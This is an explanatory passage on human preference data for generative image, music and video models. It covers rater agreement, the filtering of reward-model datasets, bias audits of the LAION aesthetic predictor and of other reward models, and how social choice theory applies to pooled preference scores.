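Alpha can treat scores of 4 and 5 as a small disagreement and scores of 1 and 5 as a large one, while ordinary kappa treats both as complete disagreement. For *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people in ten countries give generated pictures an overall score from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.36 across the whole dataset, but Fleiss' kappa in the individual countries was only 0.06 to 0.14.

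When Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from squared differences between scores, it roughly equals the image effect's share of the total variance, which is 0.27 in the previous section's hypothetical study. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, it describes single ratings and stays about the same however many people take part.

### What the image datasets report

The best-known image datasets differ widely in who rated them and how often. AVA is the collection of contest photographs that helped to train the LAION scorer. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) logged the choices of users of a free web application, who wrote their own prompts and picked between the resulting images. For *ImageReward* (2023), hired raters scored pictures on fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked them, which gave 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts. For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues hired 57 people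 to build HPD v2. HPD v3 is the dataset behind the HPSv3 reward model. The table combines these datasets' figures with counts by Maerten and colleagues. Datasets from before 2025 are now of historical interest, since they cover generators that developers have long since replaced.

| Dataset | Raters | Ratings per item | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA (2012, history) | Users of a photo-contest website | About 200 per photograph | Spread of scores only |
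| Pick-a-Pic (2023, history) | About 5,000 web users in version 2 | One choice per comparison | None |
| ImageReward (2023, history) | Hired raters | Mostly one | Two raters agree on 65.3% |
| HPD v2 (2023, history) | 57 hired raters | One in training, ten in the test set | Two raters agree on 78.1% |
| HPD v3 (2025) | Students, freelancers, artists and others | 9 to 19 per pair | "Convergence" of 76.5% |

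Four-fifths of HPD v2's 798,090 choices come from training groups that one person ranked alone, so the 78.1% agreement between raters describes only the test set. By the formula above, a model that doesn't know the rater could get at most 87.5% of such votes right. Wu and colleagues also found that single raters agreed with the average ranking 85.0% of the time, which is consistent with that limit. Their model reached 83.3% on this test set, and HPSv3 later reached 85.4%. Both predict a rater's choices better than another rater does, as a model of average taste should. Models probably can't gain much more accuracy on this test without information about who is judging.

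ImageReward's test set leaves more doubt about how much models can still improve. Two raters agree 65.3% of the time, which puts the ceiling on a model's accuracy anywhere from 65% to 78%. HPSv3 scores 66.8%, so it may be almost at the ceiling or 11 points below it. Wu and colleagues also report that one rater agrees with the average 53.9% of the time on this set, which is hard to reconcile with the higher agreement between two raters.

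These averages depend heavily on which pictures the raters compared. In HPD v2, raters agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing GLIDE, an early and weak generator, with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.2% of pairs comparing Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 2.0. A dataset with many poor pictures will therefore show high agreement even if its raters have different tastes. Tuning mostly uses comparisons between pictures from one generator, where the gaps in quality are small, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how much raters agree on those comparisons.

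The 76.5% for HPD v3 is harder to interpret. Ma and colleagues call this figure convergence and describe it as agreement among raters, but they give no formula. They compare it with a convergence of 59.9% for HPD v2 and conclude that their dataset is more reliable. However, 59.9% is well below the 78.1% that Wu and colleagues found, and it can't be the average size of the majority among ten raters, because ten raters choosing at random would produce an average majority of 62%. The comparison may be fair on Ma and colleagues' measure, but 76.5% can't be used in the ceiling formula.

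### Looks, prompts and anatomy

If disagreement came mainly from taste, raters should agree less about how a picture looks than about whether it matches the prompt. *HPSv3++* (2026), which describes a successor to HPSv3, offers one test of this. Raters compared pictures that a single generator had made for the same prompt, and judged fit to the prompt and aesthetic quality separately. The reward model trained on these judgments predicted 88.1% of those on fit and 79.1% of those on aesthetic quality.

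The gap is in the expected direction, but it was measured after the developers filtered the verdicts. They discarded a verdict when two automated judges, a vision-language model and HPSv3 itself, both disagreed with the human rater. This removed about 50,000 of 145,000 verdicts on fit and 47,000 of 164,000 on aesthetics. In the worst case, where the new model agreed with the judges on every discarded verdict, its accuracy on the original verdicts would be about 58% for fit and 57% for aesthetics, and the gap would almost disappear. The 9-point difference therefore holds only for verdicts that matched at least one automated judge. Using HPSv3 as a judge also biases the filter toward new verdicts that match the average taste of earlier raters.

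Nayak and colleagues had three raters judge each picture and found almost the same level of agreement on fit to the prompt as on image quality. Alpha was 0.32 for fit and 0.28 for quality, which in their study meant distortions, artefacts and unrealistic objects more than beauty. At 0.28, the average of three ratings would correlate at only about 0.54 with the average from three other people. Part of the reason for the similar agreement may be that good generators now make few gross errors, so raters are left to judge small ones. Fit was also unusually hard to judge in this study because raters had to consider both the prompt's words and what it implied in their own culture, such as a sacred fire at a Hindu wedding.

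Nayak and colleagues also asked raters to explain their scores. The explanations showed that raters can see the same fault but differ over how much it matters, which is neither a difference of taste nor a mistake. Two Polish raters objected that the food in a picture meant to show a family passing a plate of pierogi was not pierogi, but one gave the picture 0 for fit and the other gave it 0.5. Scores also differed by age. Raters over 45 gave an average of 0.68, compared with 0.75 for those under 25, while random splits of the raters differed by only 0.01.

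*What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) used more axes. Over 40 AI researchers compared pairs of pictures on aesthetics, artefacts, anatomy, composition, the presence of the requested objects, style and overall quality. Alpha was well above zero on all seven, and lowest for style and artefacts, which raters often marked as not relevant. However, only one person judged each pair, and the paper calculates alpha from the ratings each generator received. Alpha therefore shows that people broadly agree on which generators are good, but not that two people would choose the same picture.

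Their other experiments give better evidence about anatomy, because they built test pictures with known answers. A human evaluator was right about 99% of pictures when judging whether one object stood above, below or beside another as described, but only 78.2% when judging whether a rendered human body was anatomically possible. Anatomical possibility isn't a matter of taste, so the other 21.8% of those judgments were errors. Disagreement about anatomy in a preference dataset may also be mostly error.

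The two studies also differ in what they found drives an overall verdict. In Nayak and colleagues' data, the overall score correlated at 0.68 with fit to the prompt and 0.45 with image quality. In Parthasarathy and colleagues' data, the overall choice depended strongly on aesthetics and only weakly on whether the requested objects were there. Nayak and colleagues showed raters one picture at a time, while Parthasarathy and colleagues showed two side by side. When both pictures contain the requested objects, as they often do, raters can choose only by looks. Pairwise preferences may therefore reflect taste more than scores for the same pictures do, and so contain more disagreement.

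### The same figure from taste or from error

Two raters would agree on 62.5% of pairs if everyone had the same taste but clicked on the wrong picture a quarter of the time. They would agree just as often if nobody made mistakes but, on each pair, a quarter of people preferred the picture that the others rejected. In either case, a reward model that doesn't know the rater can predict 75% of choices correctly.

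A developer gains nothing by personalizing a model for the first population, because the majority's choice suits everyone. Personalizing would help in the second, where the majority's choice disappoints one user in four and a model with information about each person's taste could be right every time. If asked again, people in the first population would repeat their choice 62.5% of the time, while people in the second would always repeat it.

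Most preference datasets contain no such repeats, so a developer can't separate taste from error. When a pair has only one vote, the developer also can't tell whether anyone else would have disagreed. AVA's 200 scores per photograph show how widely opinions vary, but not whether the person who disliked one sunset also disliked the next.

Pick-a-Pic is a partial exception, because it records an anonymous identifier for each user. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) takes the 631 users with the longest histories and sets aside 50 comparisons from each for testing. If a user's earlier choices predict her later ones better than other people's choices do, some of her disagreement with the crowd must be stable. The improvement in prediction gives a lower limit on the role of individual taste, since a model may miss real patterns. But users mostly judged pictures made from their own prompts, so the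 dataset can't show how two of them would have voted on the same pair.

### What HPSv3's filters remove

HPSv3 is a good case for examining how much disagreement about taste a filter removes along with error, because Ma and colleagues filtered both raters and image pairs and described their method.

Raters had to match professional artists' preferences on at least 16 of 20 pairs. The pairs came from a set of 600 that twenty artists had judged with a convergence of 80%. Someone guessing at random would pass 0.6% of the time, so the test excludes nearly everyone who doesn't look at the pairs, but it also excludes many people who do. A careful person who shares the artists' preference on 75% of pairs would pass only 41% of the time, while one who shares it on 90% would pass 96% of the time. If the 80% means that a typical artist agreed with the panel on four out of five pairs, more than a third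 of the artists would have failed the test.

The people who passed were 56% women and 44% men. About 89% were between 18 and 40, and the largest group, at 39%, was aged 21 to 30. Ma and colleagues count the raters' youth as an advantage because young raters know current fashions. It could also shift the average score, since Nayak and colleagues' older raters gave lower scores.

The second filter dropped pairs that divided the raters. Ma and colleagues required 95% confidence for training and also mention a 90% agreement threshold for the dataset. Confidence differs from the share of raters who agreed. In one of their examples, 8 of 9 raters (89%) chose the same picture and the pair got a confidence of 0.98. In another, 18 of 19 raters (94.7%) agreed and the confidence was 0.95.

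There is a good case for filters like these, because wrong votes make it harder for a reward model to learn even the preferences that everyone shares. In the second example, the raters took 5.7 seconds on average, but the fastest answered in less than one second, which is hardly long enough to read a prompt and compare two pictures. Ma and colleagues also trained the same model on Pick-a-Pic alone, and it predicted 70.6% of that dataset's test choices. Training on the full mix, which included the filtered pairs, raised this to 72.8%. The mix was also larger and more varied, so the gain can't all be due to filtering, but filtering evidently didn't stop the model from predicting what unscreened users chose.

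Guo and colleagues object that the age profile, the test against artists and the confidence threshold all narrow the dataset in the same direction, and that discarding pairs on which raters disagree removes the cases where unconventional preferences would show up. Someone who likes harsh lighting or clashing colours will often disagree with the other raters, and a pair with several such dissenters never reaches the reward model.

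The filter also exaggerates agreement on the contested pairs it keeps. Suppose the public is split three to one on a pair, and the filter keeps the pair only if at least eight of nine raters agree. The pair has a 30% chance of being kept, and if it is, the data will record a nearly unanimous choice. If at least 18 of 19 raters must agree, the chance falls to 3%. A reward model trained on the filtered data will have too few contested pairs to learn from and will overestimate how one-sided those few are.

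The objection, however, applies to less of HPSv3's training data than Guo and colleagues suggest. They write that only pairs above the confidence threshold went into training, but Ma and colleagues report that 652,000 of about 1.52 million training pairs went through this filter. Another 250,000 came from HPD v2, selected by a model that Ma and colleagues had trained on hand-picked examples. The other 620,000 came from Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and choices by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Many of those are single votes that nobody screened for agreement. HPSv3 therefore learned from some minority tastes, but its single score averages them with all the other votes.

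A developer could remove errors while discarding fewer real differences in taste by checking raters on things unrelated to taste. Very fast answers, or different answers to a repeated question, are signs of carelessness whichever picture the rater prefers. Disagreement with artists is a much weaker sign of carelessness.

### Music and video

Music developers have faced the same problem with fewer raters. The best-known early preference set comes from *MusicRL* (2024), for which Cideron and colleagues at Google collected about 300,000 pairwise preferences from users of a music generator. Tuning the generator on separate rewards for sound quality and fit to the prompt improved it, but listeners liked it best when the researchers added the users' preferences. They concluded that quality and fit account for only part of what people prefer in music. The rest may include shared tastes, such as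 a liking for a good melody, as well as individual ones.

More recent datasets ask raters to score separate aspects of a recording. For *SongEval* (2025), 16 people with musical backgrounds rated 2,399 full-length songs on aspects such as memorability and clarity of structure, though a small expert panel can't represent the range of listeners. Meta's *Audiobox Aesthetics* (2025) separates how well a recording is produced from how much people enjoy it, which keeps technical faults from being mistaken for dislike.

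The experiment with Brazilian singers from the previous section gives a rough upper limit on how well a model could predict musical preferences. If its ratings of pop singing follow bell curves, a model using only average taste could predict which of two pop recordings a listener would rate higher about 62% of the time. A model with perfect information about the listener's own taste would be right about 75% of the time. No model could do better, because the listeners were inconsistent in their own ratings. Information about the individual listener therefore adds at most 13 points, slightly more than the 12 that average taste adds over guessing.

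The preference set behind StepAudio 3 keeps only the pair with the widest gap in each group of four. As with GLIDE and Stable Diffusion, people should agree more easily about such pairs than about two versions of similar quality. The generator learns clearly what to avoid but gets little information about the choices on which listeners differ.

Video developers usually ask raters to judge looks, motion and fit to the prompt separately. *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, did this for about 182,000 examples. Developers can then measure agreement on each axis instead of attributing every disagreement to taste.

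For *LogiStory* (2026), a study of picture sequences that tell a story, 30 people rated stories from eight systems. Such sequences share some of video's demands. Alpha was 0.82 for whether events followed logically, 0.78 for whether characters and objects stayed the same, 0.70 for readability and 0.60 for aesthetic appeal. The researchers suspected that agreement on appeal was lower because some of the systems produced very similar pictures. When they kept only four systems that differed more, alpha rose to 0.86 for appeal and 0.84 for readability. The raters' tastes were the same in both calculations, and alpha rose because the remaining systems were further apart in quality. Agreement about video is therefore likely to fall as the leading generators come to resemble each other.

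## Whose taste do the standard aesthetic scorers carry?

A skewed set of raters matters more for an aesthetic scorer than for most reward models, because developers use the scorer to filter billions of images before training starts. In the fullest study of such a scorer, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested which pictures the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor rates highly, then used public records to reconstruct how LAION built it.

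### What the threshold decides

The predictor is the small CLIP-based scorer described earlier. It doesn't use the caption, so a picture gets the same score whatever its purpose.

LAION scored 2.37 billion English-captioned images and published subsets at several cut-offs. About 1.2 billion images scored at least 4.5, 600 million at least 5, 12 million at least 6 and 625,000 at least 6.5. The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on the images scoring 5 or more. Researchers often treat 6.5 as the threshold for high quality. They fine-tune generators on that subset, and some evaluate a generator by the share of its outputs that score above 6.5.

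Only about one web image in 3,800 scores 6.5 or higher, so failing that threshold is normal. Lowering it to 6 lets in 19 times as many images, so small differences in score change the pass rate a great deal.

### Captions, museum images and paintings

Taylor and colleagues first compared captions in the 6.5 subset with those in the whole 4.5 set. For each identity term they calculated the pointwise mutual information, which is zero if the term is equally common in both:

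    PMI = log(share of passing captions with the term / share of all captions with the term)

"Woman" and "women" had the highest value of all the terms and appeared in 15,706 passing captions. Captions mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often than chance would predict. The passing captions included 102 with "gay" or "gays", 20 with "lesbian" or "lesbians", and none with "non-binary". Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists passed more often than those mentioning Jews or Muslims.

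These figures describe the data a generator trained on the subset would learn from, but they don't show that swapping a man for a woman would raise a picture's score. The 6.5 subset draws more on sites where artists and photographers show their work, while shops and stock agencies supply much of the larger set. If artists' captions mention women more often than shops' captions do, the filter would favour women even if the predictor's scores didn't depend on who was in the picture. Some search terms are also ambiguous, such as "white", which matches a white dress as well as a white person.

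For the second audit, they scored 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints, 26 watercolours and 15 photographs. These are the results for ten of the museum's 19 departments:

| Department | Images | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 35 |
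| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 1 |
| Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 0 |

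The third audit used 81,444 works from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s. Of the realist works, 5.9% passed, compared with 0.5% of cubist works and none of the 4,968 abstract paintings. For Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city streets, 208 of 214 works passed. For Pablo Picasso, 1 of 762 did, and for Salvador Dalí, none of 479.

### Which findings survive the difference in medium?

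Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor reproduces an "imperial gaze", meaning that it ranks art by white, Western tastes. They point out that no African, Oceanian, Native American, Islamic or Egyptian work in the museum scored 6.5 or higher. But a photograph of a carved mask differs from an oil landscape in medium as well as culture, and they acknowledge that a preference for flat, figurative pictures may explain part of the pattern.

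These results don't fit a simple ranking by culture. The department of European sculpture and decorative arts is a useful comparison because it also consists largely of objects. Only one of its 37,709 images passed. At that rate, we would expect 0.16 passes from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania, so its lack of passes is almost no evidence about culture. The two departments' medians are also nearly identical, at 4.72 and 4.71. Greek and Roman art has the lowest median of all, though Western artists treated it as a model for centuries.

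About half of LAION's English-captioned images score below 4.5, so the museum's median Egyptian, Islamic or African work scores slightly higher than a typical web image.

A fair test for cultural bias would compare flat pictures with flat pictures, such as Chinese landscape scrolls and Persian miniatures with European landscapes. The department totals don't allow that comparison, but Asian Art had 60 passes and 60 Japanese woodblock prints passed, so probably nothing else in the department did. Katsushika Hokusai and Utagawa Hiroshige made 55 of the passing works. The museum's Asian collection also includes Chinese and Indian paintings. Their apparent absence from the passing works may reflect a real cultural skew, but it could also reflect the works' subject, colour or condition.

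The finding about realism is more reliable, because most of the WikiArt comparisons are between paintings from the same tradition. Cityscapes passed three times as often as landscapes (11.7% against 3.8%), but two painters of French streets, Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, may account for the difference. They had 376 passes between them. If WikiArt files all their works as cityscapes, the pass rate for everyone else's cityscapes is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

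The predictor seems to give high scores to attractive, recognisable views and portraits, in paint or print as well as in photographs. Taylor and colleagues suggest that it "could be more accurately described as a measure of photorealism", which is close but too narrow. Hokusai's prints, with their outlines and flat areas of colour, are not photorealistic, yet they did better than nearly everything else in the museum. European paintings passed seven times as often as photographs, although the age of the museum's photographs may count against them. Dalí had no passes, although he painted his impossible scenes in a highly realistic technique.

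Xu (2026), in *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference*, lightened or darkened the skin in 210 photographs of real faces in steps, leaving everything else unchanged. The LAION predictor scored the originals near the top and gave lower scores to both lighter and darker versions. Changing the lightness of the background instead lowered scores by about as much, and blurring the picture lowered them by roughly six times as much. Xu takes this as support for the photorealism reading. The results show that the predictor gives lower scores to altered photographs, which is compatible with a preference for photographs over other pictures but doesn't establish one.

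The same experiment found little sign of a preference for a particular skin tone. The predictor strongly favoured darker skin on AI-generated faces but slightly favoured lighter skin on real faces, where the effect was 6.5 times smaller. An audit based only on generated faces would have got the direction wrong.

### How the predictor got its scores

LAION trained the predictor on 428,632 images from three collections. About 60% came from AVA, whose photographs and votes date from 2002 to 2012 and come from dpchallenge.com, an English-language contest site. Another 34% came from Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, early AI-generated pictures that 294 AI enthusiasts rated through a chat server. The 50 most active raters gave 87.4% of those ratings. The last 6% were logos and similar images, which 18 volunteers rated.

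The typical AVA photograph had about 200 votes, while the typical picture in the other two collections had one. Since each image appeared once in the training data, a single enthusiast's rating could count as much as the average rating of 200 photographers. By a rough calculation, 50 people scored about 30% of the training images (87.4% of 34%).

In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked at the contest site's photographers. Of the 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave a location, and 95% of those were in the United States, Canada or Europe. They argue that a very small group had an outsized influence on what counts as appealing. This is right about the AI-generated pictures, but less so about AVA. The top 50 reviewers gave about 7.5 million reviews. Even if all of those reviews had gone into AVA, they would make up only about 14% of its roughly 54 million votes.

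Christoph Schuhmann, LAION's founder, made the main design choices himself. He tried several networks and kept a simple linear one because, when he looked at how each one ranked web images, he thought it did best, even though some of the others had predicted the raters' scores slightly more accurately. He also relied on his own taste to weight the three collections. He was open about this and asked for volunteers to improve the model, but LAION had not released a successor by January 2026.

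The people whose ratings make up the training data were also answering different questions. Contest voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme as well as how good it was, and the AVA paper reports that themes such as fear got lower scores. A model that ignores the theme may therefore learn to score frightening pictures lower in general. The paper also reports that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be unconventional. The dataset includes the full spread of votes for this reason, but LAION trained on each photograph's average score.

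Caldas Vianna's *Visual Artificial Intelligence's Matter of Taste* had already objected that ratings like these come from people with a particular kind of cultural capital, in Bourdieu's sense. The paper proposes collecting ratings from the Global South, from marginalised cultures, and from people who rarely use computers. That would make the average more representative, but it might not change the scores of museum objects much. The training collections consist mainly of contest photographs and generated pictures, so the predictor may score a carved mask low because it was trained on few such images. To test whether the raters' taste or the choice of training images explains the low scores, researchers would need to have new raters score the same images and then rerun LAION's method.

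### Do current generators still depend on it?

Most developers no longer describe their training data in detail, so it is hard to say how many commercial generators use the predictor. Taylor and colleagues note that Stability AI describes the training data of Stable Diffusion 3.5 vaguely, as "a wide variety of data" that includes synthetic data and filtered public data.

Some open projects still use the predictor. *MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) built a public dataset of 103.8 million images and used the predictor to remove images scoring below 5.0 from two large web collections. Those collections supply 62% of the final dataset, and a generator trained only on that dataset reached competitive results. *BlendFusion* (2026) offers the predictor as an optional filter for synthetic training images.

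The audit's best-known numbers no longer apply at a threshold of 5.0. Most works by Picasso and Dalí would pass, since their median scores are 5.51 and 5.17. More than half of abstract paintings would still fail, with a median of 4.94. Most images in 15 of the museum's 19 departments would also fail, but so would about three-quarters of ordinary web images.

Many other 2026 projects have switched to different scorers. *Fine-T2I* (2026) uses Aesthetic Predictor V2.5, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) uses ArtiMuse, and *WeLM-Image* (2026) uses its own scorer, trained on pairwise preferences. Lee and colleagues, as described earlier, use aesthetic scores only to remove very poor images. The audit's numbers can't be assumed to hold for these systems, whose scorers may have the same skews, milder ones or different ones.

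### Race and gender in other reward models

Several reward models that developers use for tuning show demographic skews. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) started with generated pictures of people from different groups and a neutral prompt such as "a photo of a doctor". To raise the reward, they then repeatedly adjusted the random noise from which the generator builds a picture.

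With HPS, an earlier relative of HPSv3, 89% of the pictures that had shown non-White people ended up showing people whom a classifier labelled White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for CLIP. Pictures that had shown White people nearly always still did. With PickScore, a reward model trained on Pick-a-Pic, the share of pictures flagged as sexual or otherwise unsafe rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

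Part of the shift in race could come from the generator. The researchers had to search for unusual noise to get pictures of some groups from a neutral prompt, so almost any change might have pushed the picture back towards the generator's default. But the procedure was the same for every reward model, so the gap between 36% and 89% must come largely from the reward models. HPS and ImageReward also ranked White faces highest in sets of closely matched pictures, even for prompts such as "dishonest".

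These results are consistent with Xu's finding that modest changes in skin lightness barely affected HPSv2 scores. People also infer race from hair and facial features, which that experiment didn't change.

### Language models as aesthetic judges

Some developers now use a vision-language model to score images. For *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), one such model rated every image's composition, colour, lighting and artistic expression. The developers removed images with faulty text or a poor match to the prompt, then kept the top 70% by aesthetic score.

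Li, Po and colleagues (2025), in *AesBiasBench*, tested 19 models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. They used 31,220 photographs that 438 people had rated. Each model judged a picture's technical quality, its aesthetic appeal and the emotion it evoked. Two of the benchmark's measures track how much a model's answers change when the prompt asks it to answer as a member of a group, such as women or people aged 18 to 21. The third, the Aesthetic Alignment Score, compares a model's answers with each group's actual ratings:

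    alignment with a group = similarity to that group's ratings - average similarity across groups

When the prompt didn't name a demographic group, 17 of the 19 models matched women's ratings of aesthetic appeal better than men's. Among age groups, 17 models best matched people aged 22 to 25, and among education groups, 17 best matched university-educated people. In a second test, on artworks, five of seven models best matched Europeans and the other two best matched people from Oceania.

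The counts show which group came first but not by how much, and Li and colleagues don't report how many raters each group had. Group size matters because averaging over more people reduces noise. In the worked example from the section on shared taste, a model that predicted shared taste perfectly would correlate at 0.92 with the average of 15 raters but at only 0.80 with the average of five. If the groups of young graduates were the largest, even an unbiased model could match them best. The agreement among models is weak evidence against this explanation because all 19 were compared with the same ratings.

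The models' reactions to group labels are easier to interpret, because the pictures stayed the same and only the prompt changed. In the InternVL2.5 family, larger models changed their answers less when the prompt named a different group. But naming a group didn't reliably bring a model closer to that group's taste. When the prompt specified gender in the emotion task, most models' answers moved further from women's ratings, and 17 of the 19 now matched men's ratings best.

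## What happens when different tastes are fitted with one score?

A developer could reduce the skews described above by recruiting raters who match the public in age, country and schooling, but the reward model would still give each picture one score for everyone. Which pictures score highest depends partly on whether people with opposite tastes share a second choice.

### When people share a second choice

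Suppose a generator can answer a prompt with a vivid, a middling or a muted picture. Half of the raters love vivid colours and hate muted ones, and the other half feel the reverse. Everyone likes the middling picture fairly well. On the scale of the Bradley–Terry formula, their likings are:

| | Vivid | Middling | Muted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the raters | 2 | 1.5 | -2 |
| The other half | -2 | 1.5 | 2 |
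| Average liking | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |

The developer pools the votes without recording who cast them. When raters compare the middling picture with the vivid one, it wins this often:

    fans of vivid:  1 / (1 + exp(-(1.5 - 2)))  = 0.378
    fans of muted:  1 / (1 + exp(-(1.5 + 2)))  = 0.971
    all votes:      (0.378 + 0.971) / 2        = 0.674

When raters choose between the vivid picture and the middling one, fans of vivid colour only slightly prefer the vivid picture, while fans of muted colour nearly always choose the middling one. The middling picture therefore wins 67% of these votes and, by symmetry, 67% of those against the muted picture. The vivid and muted pictures tie. A single set of scores fits all three results exactly, with the middling picture scoring ln(0.674/0.326), or 0.73, higher than each of the others.

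In the standard tuned policy, each picture's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(score/β). If the three pictures start with equal shares and β is 0.2, the middling picture's lead of 0.73 makes it about 38 times as likely as each of the others. Its share of outputs becomes 38/(38 + 1 + 1), or 95%, although it is nobody's favourite. Each person's favourite falls from a third of outputs to 2.5%.

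The reward model is right to favour the middling picture, which has the highest average liking. A developer who had to show everyone the same picture should choose it. Tuning raises the average liking of outputs from 0.5 to about 1.4, but a generator that gave each person their favourite would reach 2, which no single picture can do.

A compromise can win even if people like it much less than their favourite. If everyone valued the middling picture at only 0.5, each person would choose their favourite over it 82% of the time. It would still win 55% of the pooled votes against either rival, because the people who hate that rival vote against it so consistently. With β at 0.1, the middling picture would make up 81% of outputs.

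### When the majority wins

Now remove the middling picture, and suppose that 60% of raters prefer vivid and 40% prefer muted, with the same strengths as before. The vivid picture wins 98.2% of the votes of its fans and 1.8% of the others' votes, which comes to 59.6% overall. That gives it a lead of 0.39. With only two pictures, the tuned policy has a simple form:

    odds of vivid in outputs = starting odds × (odds of vivid in votes)^(1/β)

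The odds in the votes are 0.596/0.404, or 1.48. If the two pictures start level, the outputs depend on β as follows:

| β | Vivid pictures among outputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.2 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

At β = 1, the generator's outputs split in the same proportions as the raters' votes, which is roughly what Sorensen and colleagues call distributional pluralism. Any smaller β exaggerates the majority, and at 0.1 a 60/40 split among raters becomes 98/2 among outputs. These shares are the target of training, so a developer who stops early will get less extreme ones.

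The majority's average liking rises from 0 to 1.9 and the minority's falls from 0 to -1.9. The overall average rises from 0 to 0.38 because the majority is larger. A reward model that scored each group separately would put vivid ahead by 4 in one group and behind by 4 in the other, instead of ahead by 0.39 in the pooled score.

### What the pooled score ranks by

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled score ranks many pictures by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. A picture's Borda count is the share of pairwise votes it wins against a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

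Training stops improving the scores once they correctly predict how many wins each picture had. Predicted wins rise with a picture's score, so the picture with more wins must end up with the higher score. The proof assumes unlimited votes, equally many for every pair, and a model that can give each picture any score. Real reward models meet these conditions only roughly.

An average over rivals depends on which rivals are there. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer vivid to muted, and for simplicity that they never misclick. The developer adds a sepia picture, which everyone likes less than the muted one:

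| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Vivid | Muted | Sepia |
| 40% | Muted | Sepia | Vivid |

The vivid picture wins 60% of its votes against each rival. The muted picture wins 40% against the vivid one and 100% against the sepia one, an average of 70%, so it now gets the highest score. With β at 0.1 and equal starting shares, about 95% of outputs would be muted. Without the sepia picture, 98% would be vivid, even though the raters' tastes are the same in both cases. A developer who collects many comparisons among muted pictures could cause this reversal without noticing.

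Raters who like the vivid picture best could reverse the result by lying. If they all claimed to prefer sepia to muted, the muted picture's average would drop to 40% and the vivid one would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can therefore gain by misreporting their preferences. Hired raters have little reason to lie, but people who vote on a public site may care about the outcome.

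Borda count can also differ sharply from average liking when some pictures divide people more than others. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this with artificial items numbered from 0 to 1. Everyone valued items below 0.8 at their own number. For items from 0.8 upwards, half the people valued each item at twice its number and the other half valued it at zero, so the average still equalled the number. The scores from standard preference learning closely followed the Borda count, which ranks a divisive item with an average liking of 0.9 level with an item that everyone values at 0.4.

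This happens because a vote records which item a person prefers but not by how much. A fan who values an item at 1.8 votes for it each time, as she would if she liked it only slightly more than its rivals. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking will match average liking if people's departures from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every item. That assumption is plausible for raters' mistakes but less so for taste, since a harsh flash photograph probably divides people more than a sunset does.

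They also prove that no other way of processing the votes would always fix the problem. If raters choose without error, two populations can cast exactly the same votes even though one likes vivid more on average and the other likes muted more. However, underweighting strong feelings does stop a few people with extreme reactions from deciding the outcome for everyone.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

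The sepia example illustrates a famous result in social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered methods that turn any possible set of individual rankings into one group ranking. With three or more options, he proved, no method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
- The group's order of A and B depends only on how each person orders A and B.
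- No one person's ranking always decides the group's.

Borda count meets the first and third conditions but fails the second, because adding sepia changed the order of vivid and muted. Any other rule for ranking pictures would also fail one of the conditions.

Under the theorem, some rules are still better than others, and some sets of tastes are still easy to combine. If each rater had an ideal level of colour and liked pictures less the further their colour was from that level, majority votes between pairs would produce a consistent ranking, with the middle rater's ideal at the top. Arrow's proof requires a method that works for all possible tastes, including ones nobody has.

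It also covers only rankings. If raters give scores and a one-point gap means the same to all of them, ranking pictures by their average score satisfies all three conditions. A strict rater like Anna from the earlier example doesn't distort the ranking when everyone rates every picture. But a rater who uses only 3 and 4 would have less influence than one who uses 1 and 5, and the developer can't tell whether the first rater feels less strongly or just uses the scale cautiously.

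Arrow's theorem applies when a group needs one ranking. Members of a parliament have to live under the same law, but two people using an image generator can receive different pictures, so the theorem is a reason to ask whether they need a common ranking.

### How much average liking can be lost?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how far a tuned model can fall short of the best result for its users on average. They adapted a measure from voting theory called distortion:

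    distortion = best possible average liking / average liking after tuning

A method's distortion is the highest value of this ratio over all possible populations. Each rater values each item between 0 and 1, and her votes follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to her own values. A number s, which Gölz and colleagues call β, sets how consistently raters choose the item they value more. At s = 4, a rater picks an item she values at 1 over one she values at 0 about 98% of the time, as in the examples above.

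If each rater votes only once, no method can guarantee a distortion below

    (s/2) × (1 + exp(-s)) / (1 - exp(-s))

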